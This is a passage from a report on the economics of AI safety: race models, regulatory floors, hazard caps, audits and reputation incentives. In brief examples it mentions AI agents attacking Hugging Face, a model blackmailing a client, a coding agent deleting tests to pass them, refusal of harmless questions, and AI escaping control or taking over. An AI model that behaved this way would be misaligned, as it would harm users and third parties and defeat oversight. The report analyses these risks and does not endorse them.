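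Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) considers the first of the three steps, admitting evaluators, a credible signal because Anthropic spends money and gives up confidentiality and freedom to do it, while the other two steps would also bind its competitors. Il Foglio's other article argues that a company's self-imposed restriction becomes a competitive advantage once the state extends it to others. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) adds that audits are a fixed cost, which a large company can absorb more easily than a startup.

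In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the firms would not form a cartel to slow down if there were no danger, because racing would be worth 5 years of current profit to each firm and pacing only 4. But this result requires α to be well above β. If one firm's progress came almost entirely at the other's expense, racing would hardly raise their combined profits, and both would prefer to slow down even if the danger were tiny. An observer could not tell whether two developers who slowed down together feared a disaster or just wanted to avoid costly competition. The model also leaves out customers, who lose when useful products arrive later.

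Antitrust law could prevent even a slowdown that developers wanted for safety reasons. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, warns that a collective pause might violate the law. It also says that every developer has kept going because none could be confident that the others would pause too. Amodei wants the government to mediate, or at least enable, discussions among developers about slowing down.

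In the model, the firms need no contract because each does better by pacing once it expects the other to pace. But when the hazard is in the middle range, they could just as well expect each other to race. The paper does not explain how they would come to expect pacing, though talking to each other would be an obvious way. Sacks's advice to slow down without any agreement is safest when the hazard is above the middle range. Within that range, a developer that slows down alone could end up worse off than if it had kept racing.

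### When shared ruin drops out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion, that a shared disaster does not discourage racing however large it is. In this model, two players are ready to deploy AGI. The first to do so pays a cost *K* and wins a prize *V* if the system is safe, which has probability *p*. The other gets nothing. If the system is unsafe, both lose *H*. The first player therefore expects

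*pV* − (1 − *p*)*H* − *K*

and the second expects −(1 − *p*)*H*. Since the expected loss from a disaster is the same for both, it cancels when a player compares the two positions. Going first is better whenever *V* is greater than *K*/*p*.

Suppose *p* is 0.8, *K* is 4 and *H* is 100. Each player then wants to deploy first if the prize is worth more than 5, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 30. The paper calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Players in this region deploy at an expected loss because they expect to lose more if the rival goes first. Doubling *H* to 200 leaves the lower limit at 5 but raises the upper limit to 55, so a worse disaster makes the region larger.

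The pressure is stronger when players trust their own safety work more than their rival's. If a player thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has 78%, it will deploy once the prize exceeds 2.5 instead of 5. A larger *H* lowers this threshold further, so the players who fear disaster most have the strongest reason to deploy early. Amodei acknowledges a similar tension in his second essay. He thinks Anthropic can do more to move the industry towards safer practices when it leads, but that leading also speeds up the field.

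The winner-takes-all prize makes players hurry, but it does not cause the cancellation. If they shared the prize, each would wait until it was larger, but the loss from a disaster would still cancel out. In the example with *H* at 100, the first player would wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two of them together only if the second received about 45% of the prize.

The loss cancels because the model compares going first with going second at the same date. Someone deploys on that date either way, so a player that holds back changes who deploys but not how dangerous deployment is. Suppose instead that holding back led both players to wait a year, and that safety research raised *p* to 0.9 in the meantime. Each player's expected loss from a disaster would fall from 20 to 10, so the loss would no longer cancel, and a larger *H* would make waiting more attractive.

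The paper defends its assumption by treating the rival's acceleration as the default in a race that has already begun. It points out that the countries studied by Abraham and colleagues choose whether to cooperate before the race starts. The same cancellation can occur in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* if two firms have equal capability and one always races. The other firm then cannot reduce the hazard by slowing down, because the racing firm alone determines how far the frontier is above safety. The models reach opposite conclusions because Fudenberg and Koh allow for a rival that responds to restraint by restraining itself.

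The two models also make different assumptions about how a race ends. In the preemption model, reliable monitoring calms the race while both players are far from AGI, but a player that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the race has no end, so a firm that slows down can always resume racing if its rival breaks the bargain. If AGI gave its first developer a permanent advantage, that threat would weaken as AGI approached, because the winner would have nothing to fear from a rival that started racing again.

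## The view that binding rules are needed

Developers leave out the public's interests both when they compete and when they bargain with each other. In the four-developer example, even a perfect bargain would produce only half the safety investment a planner would want. People who favour binding rules, meaning legal requirements with penalties, conclude that a law has to make up the difference.

A law can also remove the need for developers to trust each other. In the one-move game at the start of the report, two developers both cut safety work and get 0, although each would get 1 if both invested. Suppose the law fines a developer 1.5 for cutting. If its rival invests, a developer now gets 1 by investing and 0.5 by cutting. If its rival cuts, it loses 1 by investing and 1.5 by cutting. Both therefore invest, and neither pays the fine. If inspectors catch only one offender in four, the fine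 has to exceed 4 to deter cutting.

Companies can therefore want rules for selfish reasons. Bueno de Mesquita, quoted in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, says that firms may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to keep up with rivals by sacrificing safety. This complicates the charge that established companies seek regulation to keep out newcomers, since either motive could lead them to support it publicly. But even companies that sincerely want safety rules would ask for too little, because they would not count the benefits to the public.

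### Minimum effort or minimum safety

A safety floor can apply to a developer's annual investment or to the stock of protection it holds. Suppose developers invest 1 unit a year and hold a stock of 5, as they do in the simple model when δ is 0.2. A regulator makes either number the legal minimum, which changes nothing at first, and δ then rises to 0.7.

| At δ = 0.7 | Investment per year | Cost per year | Steady safety stock |
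|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0.375 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Spending floor of 1 unit a year | 1 | 5 | 1.4 |
| Level floor of 5 | 3.5 | 61.25 | 5 |
| Planner's choice | 1.5 | 11.25 | 2.1 |

Because the spending floor fixes only developers' effort, the stock of safety falls to 3.2 after one year and 2.3 after two, even though every developer obeys the law. The level floor keeps the stock at 5 but makes compliance twelve times as expensive.

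Neither number suits both decay rates. At a δ of 0.2, the planner would want a stock of 20, so a floor of 5 is far too low. At 0.7 the same floor is too high, because it costs 61.25 a year and produces benefits of only 60, counting each unit as worth 12 to everyone combined. The spending floor does better at that rate, producing benefits of about 17 at a cost of 5. This ranking assumes that every unit of safety is worth the same. If a model with a stock below 5 were as dangerous as one with no protection, the spending floor would achieve nothing at 0.7.

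A spending floor is even weaker when costs rise. If *c* doubles from 10 to 20, a required budget of 5 a year pays for only 0.71 units of work, which maintains a safety stock of about 1 at the higher decay rate.

The level floor is also more likely to drive developers away. A developer earns 15 a year from a stock of 5, so at a δ of 0.7 it loses about 46 a year on safety, whereas it would gain about 1 if it could choose freely. It will comply only if access to the regulated market is worth at least 47 a year. Otherwise it will leave or serve other markets.

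Compliance with either floor is hard to measure. A developer can meet a spending floor by relabelling ordinary product work as safety spending. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that regulators can detect large amounts of computing power and can distinguish training a model from running it for customers, but that safety research is harder to distinguish from capability research. A floor on the level of safety avoids this labelling problem, but it requires a measure of safety that nobody yet has.

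### Keeping a standard up to date

Even a well-chosen requirement for safety knowledge becomes too low as models grow more dangerous. In Gan's 18-month takeoff scenario, the danger of operating an unprotected model rises from about 0.002 a month at the start to 2.8 a month at the end. A given stock of safety knowledge reduces every model's danger by the same proportion, so a law that required a fixed stock would leave the last model about 1,200 times as dangerous as the first. To keep the danger constant, the law would have to raise the required stock by enough to halve the danger about ten times.

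A rising floor requires more investment than a fixed one because developers have to add protection as well as replace what wears out. In the simple model with a δ of 0.2, a floor that starts at 5 and rises by 10% a year requires 1.5 units of investment in the first year, compared with 1 for a fixed floor. The regulator also has to replace tests that are no longer adequate for current models and estimate how much more protection the next generation needs.

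A regulator could cap the danger itself instead of revising a required stock of safety, so a more dangerous model would automatically need more protection. Gan examines whether a regulator could promise both such a cap and a limit on how long safety work delays development. The cap is a combined hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies, or about 1.6% a month each. The limit is that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, where the 12 months stand in for the lead over a foreign rival.

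The final model's unprotected hazard is 57 times the cap. At the estimated productivity of safety research, a lab using all its computing power for safety would need 17.2 months to reduce the hazard to the cap. The lab has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as estimated, no rule can both meet the cap and limit the delay to 12 months.

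Gan finds a policy that keeps both if productivity is at least 69% of the estimate. For the first 12 months, the lab stops advancing capability and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original development path a year late. By that time its computing power has quadrupled, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the lab can use the rest for safety. At 69% productivity, the probability of catastrophe falls from the scenario's 75% to 8%. Customers get nothing until month 30, so they lose 13% of the value of five years of service. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the full estimate, a version with an initial phase of 7.5 months would reduce that loss to 4.1%.

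This policy relies on early safety knowledge still protecting later models. If half of that knowledge is lost as capability rises, the policy works only if research is more productive than estimated. The regulator would then have to relax one of its promises or find another policy.

Depreciation can also change when a mandatory pause should start. Gan considers a 12-month pause during which the lab moves computing power from capability research to safety. If knowledge lasts and research productivity stays the same, it is best to start the pause immediately. If half the knowledge is lost and safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, it is best to start in month 9.2. But waiting lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%, and none of these pauses would keep the hazard under the cap.

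Rules that fix how a lab divides its computing power work more like a spending floor. They determine when models arrive but let the danger vary. One such rule in the scenario limits capability research to 7.7% of computing power and reserves 25% for safety. If safety research achieved nothing, this rule would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab would spend longer operating each dangerous model. A cap on hazard makes the schedule uncertain instead. It would delay development by 25 months if safety research were half as productive as estimated, and by 52 months if it were a quarter as productive.

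The cap is sometimes less safe than dividing computing power. Across ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works, dividing computing power lowers the probability of catastrophe by between 15 and 71 percentage points, while the cap's effect ranges from a 74-point fall to a 24-point rise. A monthly cap also limits the total danger only loosely, since a lab that stayed exactly at the cap for 30 months would face a 77% probability of catastrophe, slightly more than in the unregulated case.

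### Who has to comply

Several companies often contribute to the safety of one product. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* models a provider that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a use such as medical screening. The regulator first announces minimum safety levels. The two companies then agree how to split the revenue, the provider raises the model's safety to some level, and the specialist can raise it further. If either company walks away, both get nothing.

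In the paper's simplest case, each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, and revenue equals the final level of safety. Suppose the companies split the revenue equally.

| Minimum level | Provider's level | Final level | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
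| 0.5 for the provider | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 for the provider, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A minimum safety level of 0.49 for the specialist lowers the product's safety, which would reach 0.5 without it. The provider moves first and knows that the specialist must reach 0.49, so it stops investing and leaves all the work to the specialist. The specialist continues because it still makes a tiny profit. By the paper's formulas, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety in this case, and the lowest of these lowers it most. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect.

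The paper proves that some weak minimum backfires whenever costs take this form and the two companies share the revenue. The result also appears in simulations where the companies choose performance as well as safety. In one example with three specialists, a minimum that applied only to them lowered safety in two of the three markets.

A strong minimum for only the specialist raises safety, but the provider takes all the profit. With minimums for both, the product reaches the same level of safety and each company earns a third more than it would without regulation. The companies could not reach this outcome through promises alone. If the provider raised its level to 0.5 and trusted the specialist to reach 1, the specialist would do better by stopping at 0.75. The provider would then earn 0.125, less than if it had not raised its level. The law makes the specialist's promise believable, so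 both companies have a reason to ask for regulation.

A minimum standard that raises safety when it is set can later reduce safety if the regulator never updates it. Suppose the regulator requires 0.6 from the specialist, above the unregulated level of 0.5. If the revenue from each unit of safety then grows by 30%, the companies would reach 0.65 without any rule. The minimum is now low enough to backfire, and it holds the product at 0.6.

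*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that a minimum safety requirement for firms that use a model never makes the model's provider invest less in safety. One likely reason is that the provider in this paper invests before it bargains over its fee, so doing less safety work reduces its income. In the other model, the companies fix the revenue split before either invests. Whether a weak rule backfires could therefore depend on the contracts between developers and their customers.

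The paper's formulas also show how the rules would affect the earlier example, in which six firms each wanted a total safety level of 15 and the provider contributed 3 of it:

- **A minimum for the firms.** Any level up to 15 changes nothing. A minimum of 20 makes each firm add 17 instead of 12. This lowers the combined profits of the firms and the provider by 7.5, because the extra work costs more than the accidents it prevents.
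- **An audit of the provider.** Requiring the 35 training examples that would save the industry most leaves total safety at 15, as before, and costs the provider 4.5. An audit raises safety in this example only if it requires more than 224 examples.
- **Fines and subsidies.** Safety rises from 15 to about 21 if fines double the cost of accidents, or if a subsidy halves the price of the firms' own safety work. Fines reduce profits, while subsidies use public money. A small subsidy to the provider mostly changes who does the work.

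These results are a poor guide to auditing for model theft or catastrophe, which the firms cannot prevent on their own. The paper also assumes perfect enforcement and warns that strict rules could drive the provider out of the market.

### Standards, delays and taxes

A regulator can also control when a model comes out. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models two firms whose products improve the longer they develop them. The first to release gets the larger market share, and a poor product harms the public. A firm that releases at time *t* earns

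e^(−*rt*) × value of the product × market share

In the numerical example, the first firm gets 70% of the market and quality runs from 0 to 1. With no rule, both firms release at time 0.38, when quality is 0.32. A firm with no rival would wait until 2.40. The best release time for society is 2.64, when quality is 0.93.

A minimum quality of 0.93 achieves the best outcome, because neither firm can gain by releasing earlier. A lower minimum still helps if it is above 0.32, but one above 0.93 delays a useful product for too long. A tax equal to the harm each release causes moves the release date only to 0.78, because the first firm still gets 70% of the market. The tax still closes 54% of the gap in social welfare, because the least finished products cause the worst harm.

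Qi argues that a compulsory waiting period makes products worse if firms have to freeze their models during the review, because each firm will submit its model earlier to keep its place in the race. With a wait of 0.19, both firms would submit at 0.19 and still release at 0.38, but quality would be 0.17 instead of 0.32. If the firms could keep improving their models during the review, quality would rise.

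The profit formula does not seem to support either result. If the AI model is frozen during the review, the wait reduces the payoffs from going first and going second by the same factor, so neither firm gains a reason to submit earlier. Both would submit at 0.38 and release the same product at 0.57. If they could keep working during the review, only the release date would matter, so they would submit at 0.19 and release at 0.38, again with the same product. A short wait therefore does not change quality in the paper's model. The paper is a preliminary draft that has not been peer reviewed.

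The case for a quality standard is sounder, but the model behind it ends when the product is released, so it leaves out any later loss of safety. In the simple depreciation model with a δ of 0.7, a developer that passed a release test with a safety stock of 5 and then did no upkeep would have only 2.5 a year later. A release standard would therefore need repeated tests, or a duty to maintain protection for as long as the AI model remains in use.

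### When the danger is small

Rules can do harm if they slow down useful, low-risk technology. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which unsafe developers work faster by a factor *s* but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. When the race is short and most of the payoff comes from the final prize, developers as a group do better by all being safe if the probability of a setback is above 1 − 1/*s*. Developers who copy whatever earns more will settle on safe work by themselves only if that probability is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). The second threshold is higher because an unsafe developer that avoids a setback takes the whole prize from a safe rival.

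If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the two limits are 0.33 and 0.78, and regulation helps when the risk is between them. Above 0.78, most developers already work safely, so a rule adds little. Below 0.33, a rule that forces everyone to work safely makes developers worse off on average, because they give up speed to avoid a small risk.

These limits count harm to developers but not to the public. Han and colleagues find similar results when setbacks spread to other developers. If each setback harmed the public as much as it harmed the developer, the lower limit would fall from 0.33 to 0.17. If it harmed the public nine times as much, the limit would be about 0.03. The range in which rules do harm could therefore be very small for the catastrophes that worry most supporters of regulation.

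The model still gives a reason to apply strict rules only to the most dangerous systems. As capabilities grow, strict rules that were wasteful for a type of system could become necessary, and a regulator would have to notice the change in time to act.

### Paying people to look

All these rules need someone who can recognise unsafe work, and government inspectors may struggle to keep up with new models. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines a proposal to give this job to private regulators. The government would set safety targets and license the regulators, and each AI company would have to hire one. Competition among the regulators is supposed to produce better tests.

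How the government pays regulators matters a great deal. In the model, a bounty for each unsafe company they catch gives them little reason to improve their tests. AI companies can see whether their regulator has invested in good tests before they decide how careful to be. A regulator with good tests therefore deters unsafe work and finds nothing, so it earns no more in bounties than one with poor tests, which avoids the cost of better ones.

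Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss unsafe work they should have found. Suppose good tests cost 1 and the government pays 2 for each company. A regulator with good tests deters unsafe work and keeps 1, while one with poor tests encourages unsafe work, misses it and gets nothing.

This method works only if the government finds out about the misses, so the government still needs its own experts. Capture is also a danger, because companies choose their regulators and may prefer lenient ones. Withholding payment after a miss gives regulators a reason to resist, but a company could offer more than the government withholds. Large payments can also encourage regulators to slow down companies whose work carries little risk.

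### What current laws govern

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a common minimum standard for safety. According to Qi, it requires an assessment of high-risk systems before they go on sale. Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations must also carry out adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model fail) and report incidents, among other duties. The European Commission can demand information from these developers, evaluate the models itself and impose fines. Testing and reporting can reveal that a model is unsafe, but they do not set a minimum level of safety.

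Europe also shows that a level is hard to define. The bodies that write the Act's technical standards have repeatedly fallen behind schedule, and Qi points out that a standard nobody can define precisely may in practice amount to just a delay. In July 2026, The National Law Review reported that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

As computing power grows, more models cross the fixed threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, including some that are no longer among the most capable. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted over 30 models above the threshold, from 12 developers. A fixed safety test, by contrast, demands less and less of the newest models.

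American states have mostly chosen disclosure. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill imposing safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. The law that replaced it, SB 53, requires developers to disclose safety information but not to test quality, according to Qi. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers must register from November. Through registration, the state learns which developers to supervise, but registration does not raise safety by itself.

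Illinois has chosen audits, which can make disclosure more reliable, but their effect on safety depends on the standard the auditor applies. If auditors check only whether a developer follows its own policy, the developer still decides how much safety to provide, and it can weaken the policy when a rival pulls ahead.

None of these laws sets a minimum for safety spending. In the simple model, disclosure and audits work mainly by raising *a*, the private value of safety, because customers and investors can punish a developer whose record looks poor. These measures do little about harm to people who are not customers, which was the main reason for wanting a law.

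China goes further than the American states by requiring providers of generative AI services to file their algorithms and pass a security assessment before release. This requirement, in force since August 2023, is closer to a licence than to a disclosure rule, although how much safety it produces depends on what the assessment tests.

A company can also avoid a regional law by releasing its model elsewhere first. The law still protects the region's customers from ordinary product failures, but it offers much less protection from a catastrophe that crosses borders, since the danger may come from the least careful developer.

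The race model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues partly answers this objection. The University of Chicago reports that if one firm can convincingly commit to safer and slower development, its competitors should slow down too. A law could make that commitment convincing even if it bound only some of the firms. In the model, a government-sponsored project that put safety ahead of speed could also make private developers more cautious. Both effects depend on rivals seeing less need to hurry when a competitor slows down. A rival that saw a chance to take the lead for good might speed up instead.

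## How lab safety research differs from product quality

Markets often produce quality without rules requiring it. A hotel changes its sheets because it wants guests to come back. If customers reward a developer's safety work in the same way, competition should encourage it, and the case for special rules is weaker. Otherwise, even a well-functioning market for AI models could leave much of the work undone.

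### Quality and reputation

Even when buyers can see quality, a seller may supply too little of it. In 1975 the economist Michael Spence showed that a seller who charges everyone the same price chooses quality based on what the marginal buyer, the one closest to not buying, would pay for an improvement. Suppose a developer has 100 customers. Forty are banks that would each pay 50 more a year for a safer model, and the other 60 are small firms that would each pay only 5 more. If the developer wants to keep them all, it can raise its price by only 5, which brings in 500 more a year. If the improvement costs 1,000 a year, the developer won't make it, even though it is worth 2,300 to the customers together. When marginal buyers value quality more than other buyers do, the seller may instead supply too much. The developer could sell the banks a separate, safer version, but only if it can switch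 the safeguard on for some customers and not others.

Buyers can't assess most aspects of safety before they pay, so they have to rely on the seller's reputation. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, ask when a firm will keep a promise of high quality that no court enforces. In their model, buyers discover quality by using the product, tell each other at once, and never go back to a firm that cheated. Even so, the threat of losing customers doesn't keep firms honest in a perfectly competitive market, because the price only just covers the cost and firms have no future profit to lose. Firms stay honest only if they earn a premium above cost. Klein and Leffler trace the idea to Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned high wages because customers had to trust them with precious metals.

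Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, points out that the premium also repays a firm for building its reputation. A new firm has to sell good products at a low price until buyers learn how good they are.

Let *s* be what a firm saves by cutting quality for a year, *P* the yearly premium and *r* the discount rate. A firm that cheats gains *s* now and loses *P* in every later year. Those lost premiums are worth *P*/*r* today, so cheating pays unless

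*P*/*r* > *s*

Suppose a developer can save 10 by skipping a year of safety work, and *r* is 0.1. It keeps doing the work if its premium is more than 1 a year. With a premium of 0.8, its reputation is worth only 0.8/0.1 = 8, which is less than the 10 it would save, so it does better to skip the work and lose its customers.

This assumes customers always notice neglect. In a working version of the paper, Shapiro (1980) observes that buyers may fail to detect some attributes, such as safety features, even after purchase. If customers notice a year of neglect with probability *d*, the premium must exceed *rs*/*d*.

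| Chance that customers notice a year of neglect | Yearly premium needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 2% | 50 |

At 10%, customers would have to pay a premium for the developer's honesty equal to the cost of the safety work. At 2%, the premium would be five times that cost, and it is hard to imagine customers paying it.

Slow detection has a similar effect. *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982) shows that sellers who set their quality once choose lower quality than they would if buyers could see it, because reputation rewards quality only after a lag. Impatience also raises the premium a developer needs. A developer that discounts at 0.3 instead of 0.1 because it fears displacement by a rival needs a premium of 3 instead of 1.

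Competition can strengthen reputation as well as weaken it. In Hörner's *Reputation and Competition*, disappointed customers can switch to rivals, and the threat of losing them makes good firms work hard. But customers see only a noisy signal of that work, so they also drive some good firms out of the market after a run of bad luck.

In Klein and Leffler's and Shapiro's models, no firm ever cheats, although some real firms do. In *Does a Minimum Quality Standard Always Reduce the Price of High Quality Products?*, Panzar and Savage (2011) add random changes in cost, which lead some firms to cheat. When a reputable firm's costs are unusually high in one period, it cuts quality, charges the old price and gives up its reputation. AI developers would face this temptation whenever a new model suddenly made safety work more expensive.

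### Quality that lasts until a shock

*Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013) presents the quality model closest to a safety stock. In the model, a firm's product is either good or bad and stays that way until a shock makes it obsolete. Shocks arrive at random at an average rate λ, and quality after a shock depends on the firm's investment at that moment. A new generation of AI models is a reasonable example of such a shock, since old safeguards may stop working and new ones depend on the developer's current safety effort.

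The firm invests when the cost is below λ times the difference in value between having a good product and a bad one. If buyers could see quality and would pay 1 more a year for a good product, that difference would be 1/(*r* + λ), and the firm would invest if the yearly cost were below λ/(*r* + λ). With *r* at 0.1, that limit is 0.67 when λ is 0.2 and 0.875 when λ is 0.7. Faster obsolescence encourages investment here, whereas faster decay discourages it in the simple model, because Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's firm gets nothing for its investment until a shock arrives, while a unit of safety in the simple model protects at once and then wears out.

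When buyers can't see quality, a firm's incentive to invest in it depends on how buyers learn about it. In a 2010 working version of their paper, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn separate good news, such as a successful drug trial, from bad news, such as an exploding battery. If buyers learn only from good news, firms invest heavily to build a reputation and ease off once they have one. If buyers learn only from bad news, trusted firms keep investing because they have the most to lose, while firms that nobody trusts stop. When quality becomes obsolete very quickly, firms stop investing altogether if buyers learn only from good news, but bad news can still keep trusted firms investing.

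The public mostly learns about AI safety through bad news, so under this model the gap between trusted and distrusted developers should widen. Something like this happens on eBay, where a study cited in the working version found that sellers who receive negative feedback become more likely to receive more of it and to leave. Reputation also restrains failing firms least. In Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's *A Reputational Theory of Firm Dynamics* (2013), a firm stops investing in quality as its reputation nears the point at which it would leave the market. A developer running out of money would be in much the same position.

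### Who is hurt and who finds out

A diner who gets ill from a bad meal can punish the restaurant by eating elsewhere. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim was another company, so OpenAI's own customers had little direct reason to leave. Customers don't pay much extra for protection that goes to somebody else. Liability law could make the developer pay for such harm, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes it as an open question whether AI developers or the consumers that buy their systems should be accountable.

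Buyers must also be able to recognise what they are paying for. Klein and Leffler's example of quality that a court could hardly measure is the taste of a hamburger, which a customer can judge at the first bite. But customers cannot judge how well a developer protects its model weights, the numbers that determine what a model can do. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), summarising a Financial Times report, says that security assessments put both companies at or below the third of five levels in a RAND framework. Security at that level may stop ordinary criminals but is probably too weak against a hostile government's hackers.

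Customers who read this could still do little with the information. The model they use works just as well if someone has stolen a copy, and Anthropic maintains that no leading developer has reached the required security level, so they couldn't switch to a safer one. According to a former White House official quoted in the report, better protection would require isolating systems from outside networks and restricting what employees can access. Those measures would cost the developer money and also slow its development work.

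A careless dry cleaner ruins a shirt every few weeks, and customers hear about it. The failures that worry AI safety researchers most, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, are rare even when a developer is careless. If neglect raises the yearly chance of a serious accident from 1% to 3%, a careful developer has a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years and a careless one has a 74% chance, so most careless developers would have the same clean record as most careful ones.

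### What a failure does to rivals

If shoppers hear that bagged spinach has made people ill, many will avoid all bagged spinach because they can't tell one grower's from another's. Klein and Leffler mention this case in a footnote. When buyers can't identify the firm behind a product, poor quality reduces the whole industry's future sales, so each firm has less reason to avoid it. Something similar could happen in AI even though everyone knows the companies' names. If one developer's model blackmailed a client, a rival would find it hard to prove that its own model never would, and the client might give up on AI agents. If customers reacted to one developer's neglect by taking an equal share of their business from each of four developers, the one at fault would lose only a quarter of its premiums, and the premium needed to keep it honest would rise from 1 to 4.

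Some people in the field conclude from this that developers would be willing to share safety research but would do too little of it. Developers keep capability research secret because when one company's model can't solve a client's problem, a rival can easily show that its own model can, and win the client. A safety failure at one company hurts the others too, so each gains when a rival becomes safer and loses little by sharing its methods. But this also means that much of the benefit of a company's safety research goes to its competitors, so each company underinvests, as in the four-developer example.

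This prediction depends on safety failures being hard to compare. One objection is that much of what developers call safety research trains models to refuse certain requests, and anyone can compare refusals by asking two models the same question. If so, we would expect developers to guard this work as closely as any other improvement. The reply is that this description of safety research is out of date. Both could be right, because developers use the term for more than one kind of work.

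A developer that builds a better filter against bioweapons requests has much less protection from imitators than a drug company, which can patent a medicine and keep rivals from selling it for years. This weakens the reward for inventing safeguards. Copying does less to weaken the reward for keeping them, because in Klein and Leffler's model every honest firm earns the premium, however many there are, and a firm that drops its safeguards loses it. Markets may therefore be better at maintaining safety practices that every buyer expects than at paying for new ones.

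### When the disaster is very large

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Regulators grounded the plane, and airlines could order from Airbus instead. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, there might be no market left in which customers could switch to another developer.

A developer that caused a catastrophe would still lose its future profits. In the example with a premium of 1 and a discount rate of 0.1, it would lose 10. It would lose the same amount if a data leak drove away all its customers, so the market gives it no extra reason to guard against the much larger harm of a catastrophe. A rival's disaster could also destroy a careful developer's reputation and business. If there were a 5% chance of this each year, the careful developer should discount future premiums at 0.15 instead of 0.1, and would need a premium of 1.5 instead of 1 to have the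 same 10 at stake.

The standard for ordinary product quality is also fairly stable. A bakery whose bread was safe last year can use the same hygiene this year. But an AI developer can follow the same security rules for two years and become more dangerous, because a thief could now steal something more harmful. Security that was good enough for a chatbot is not good enough for software that can break encryption. According to US officials cited by the Free Press Journal, OpenAI and Anthropic have both developed such software, which can break some of the encryption protecting financial systems and sensitive government communications.

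In the reputation condition, a rising standard increases *s*, the saving from cutting safety work. A developer with a premium of 1.5 has a reputation worth 15. It stays honest if a year of adequate safety work costs 10, but cheats once the next generation raises the cost to 20. More powerful models may also earn larger premiums, so the outcome depends on whether the premium or the cost of safety work grows faster.

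### The part that competition does not reward

Some safety work is ordinary product quality work. A model that refuses a harmless question about cleaning products is no more useful to the person asking than one that doesn't know the answer. Users can quickly discover this by trying a rival, so developers have a strong reason to train their models to distinguish harmless requests from dangerous ones. Similarly, a coding agent that deletes its tests to make them pass has failed its customer, though the behaviour may also reveal something about its alignment.

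Allan Dafoe, who studies AI governance, has suggested thinking of safety as a residual, meaning what remains after removing everything that also helps performance. His reason is that a developer's safety is hard to separate from its competitiveness. If a kind of safety is critical to winning, competition will reward it, and nobody needs to worry about its neglect. The residual would include protecting weights from foreign governments, looking for rare behaviour that no customer has met, and monitoring models that a company uses only internally.

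On this account, developers neglect safety more when effort has more influence on who wins. If the race is close to a lottery, or one developer is too far ahead to catch, a developer gains little by cutting safety. If two developers are level, a small cut can decide the outcome. Dafoe thinks developers can neglect safety in this way even when each endangers only itself. He compares the situation to an auction in which even the losers pay their bids. The bidders waste money trying to win, although each bears only its own cost.

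A critic of this argument thinks harm to third parties matters most. Makers of cars and baby products advertise safety when customers want it. When Ford sold seat belts as a $27 option, only about 2% of its buyers took them, so Ford was leaving out something most customers didn't want to pay for. If an unsafe AI could harm only its developer and users, the critic would not expect competition to cause much trouble. For powerful AI, outsiders would bear much of the harm, so both sides expect too little safety. They would disagree more about remedies. Making developers pay for the harm they cause would solve the problem the critic sees, but in Dafoe's account two developers could still give up their safety margin trying to beat each other.

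If safety is defined as a residual, meaning whatever work competition doesn't reward, then competition neglects safety by definition and no evidence could count against the claim. The definition is more useful for asking how large the residual is and whether it is shrinking. The attack on Hugging Face probably moved some work out of the residual, because few customers before July would have asked how a developer contains its agents during a test, and afterwards a developer that couldn't answer had a commercial problem.

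### Safety work that removes the warnings

If accidents make companies spend more on safety, preventing accidents could make them spend less. This argument assumes that companies do as much safety work as their commercial interests call for. Companies, governments and the public learn from visible failures how large the risk is, and become willing to do more about it. Charities and independent researchers who prevent some of those failures also remove the warnings those failures would have given.

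In an extreme case, outside work doesn't increase the total amount of safety work. Suppose there would be ten visible incidents a year without outside work, each incident prompts companies to add one unit of safety work, and each unit of outside work prevents one incident. If outsiders do nothing, companies add ten units. If outsiders do three units, seven incidents remain and companies add seven units, so the total is still ten.

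The effect could be harmful, not just wasteful, if the kind of danger changes as models improve. While models are too weak to take control from people, others can survive a failure and learn from it as a warning. Once models are strong enough, people might discover that safety is inadequate only when a takeover happens. Work that prevents failures in today's models but won't hold for stronger ones could then leave everyone less prepared by removing these warnings. Supporters of the argument therefore prefer to fund ambitious alignment research, ways of verifying treaties, or political advocacy, none of which makes small failures less visible.

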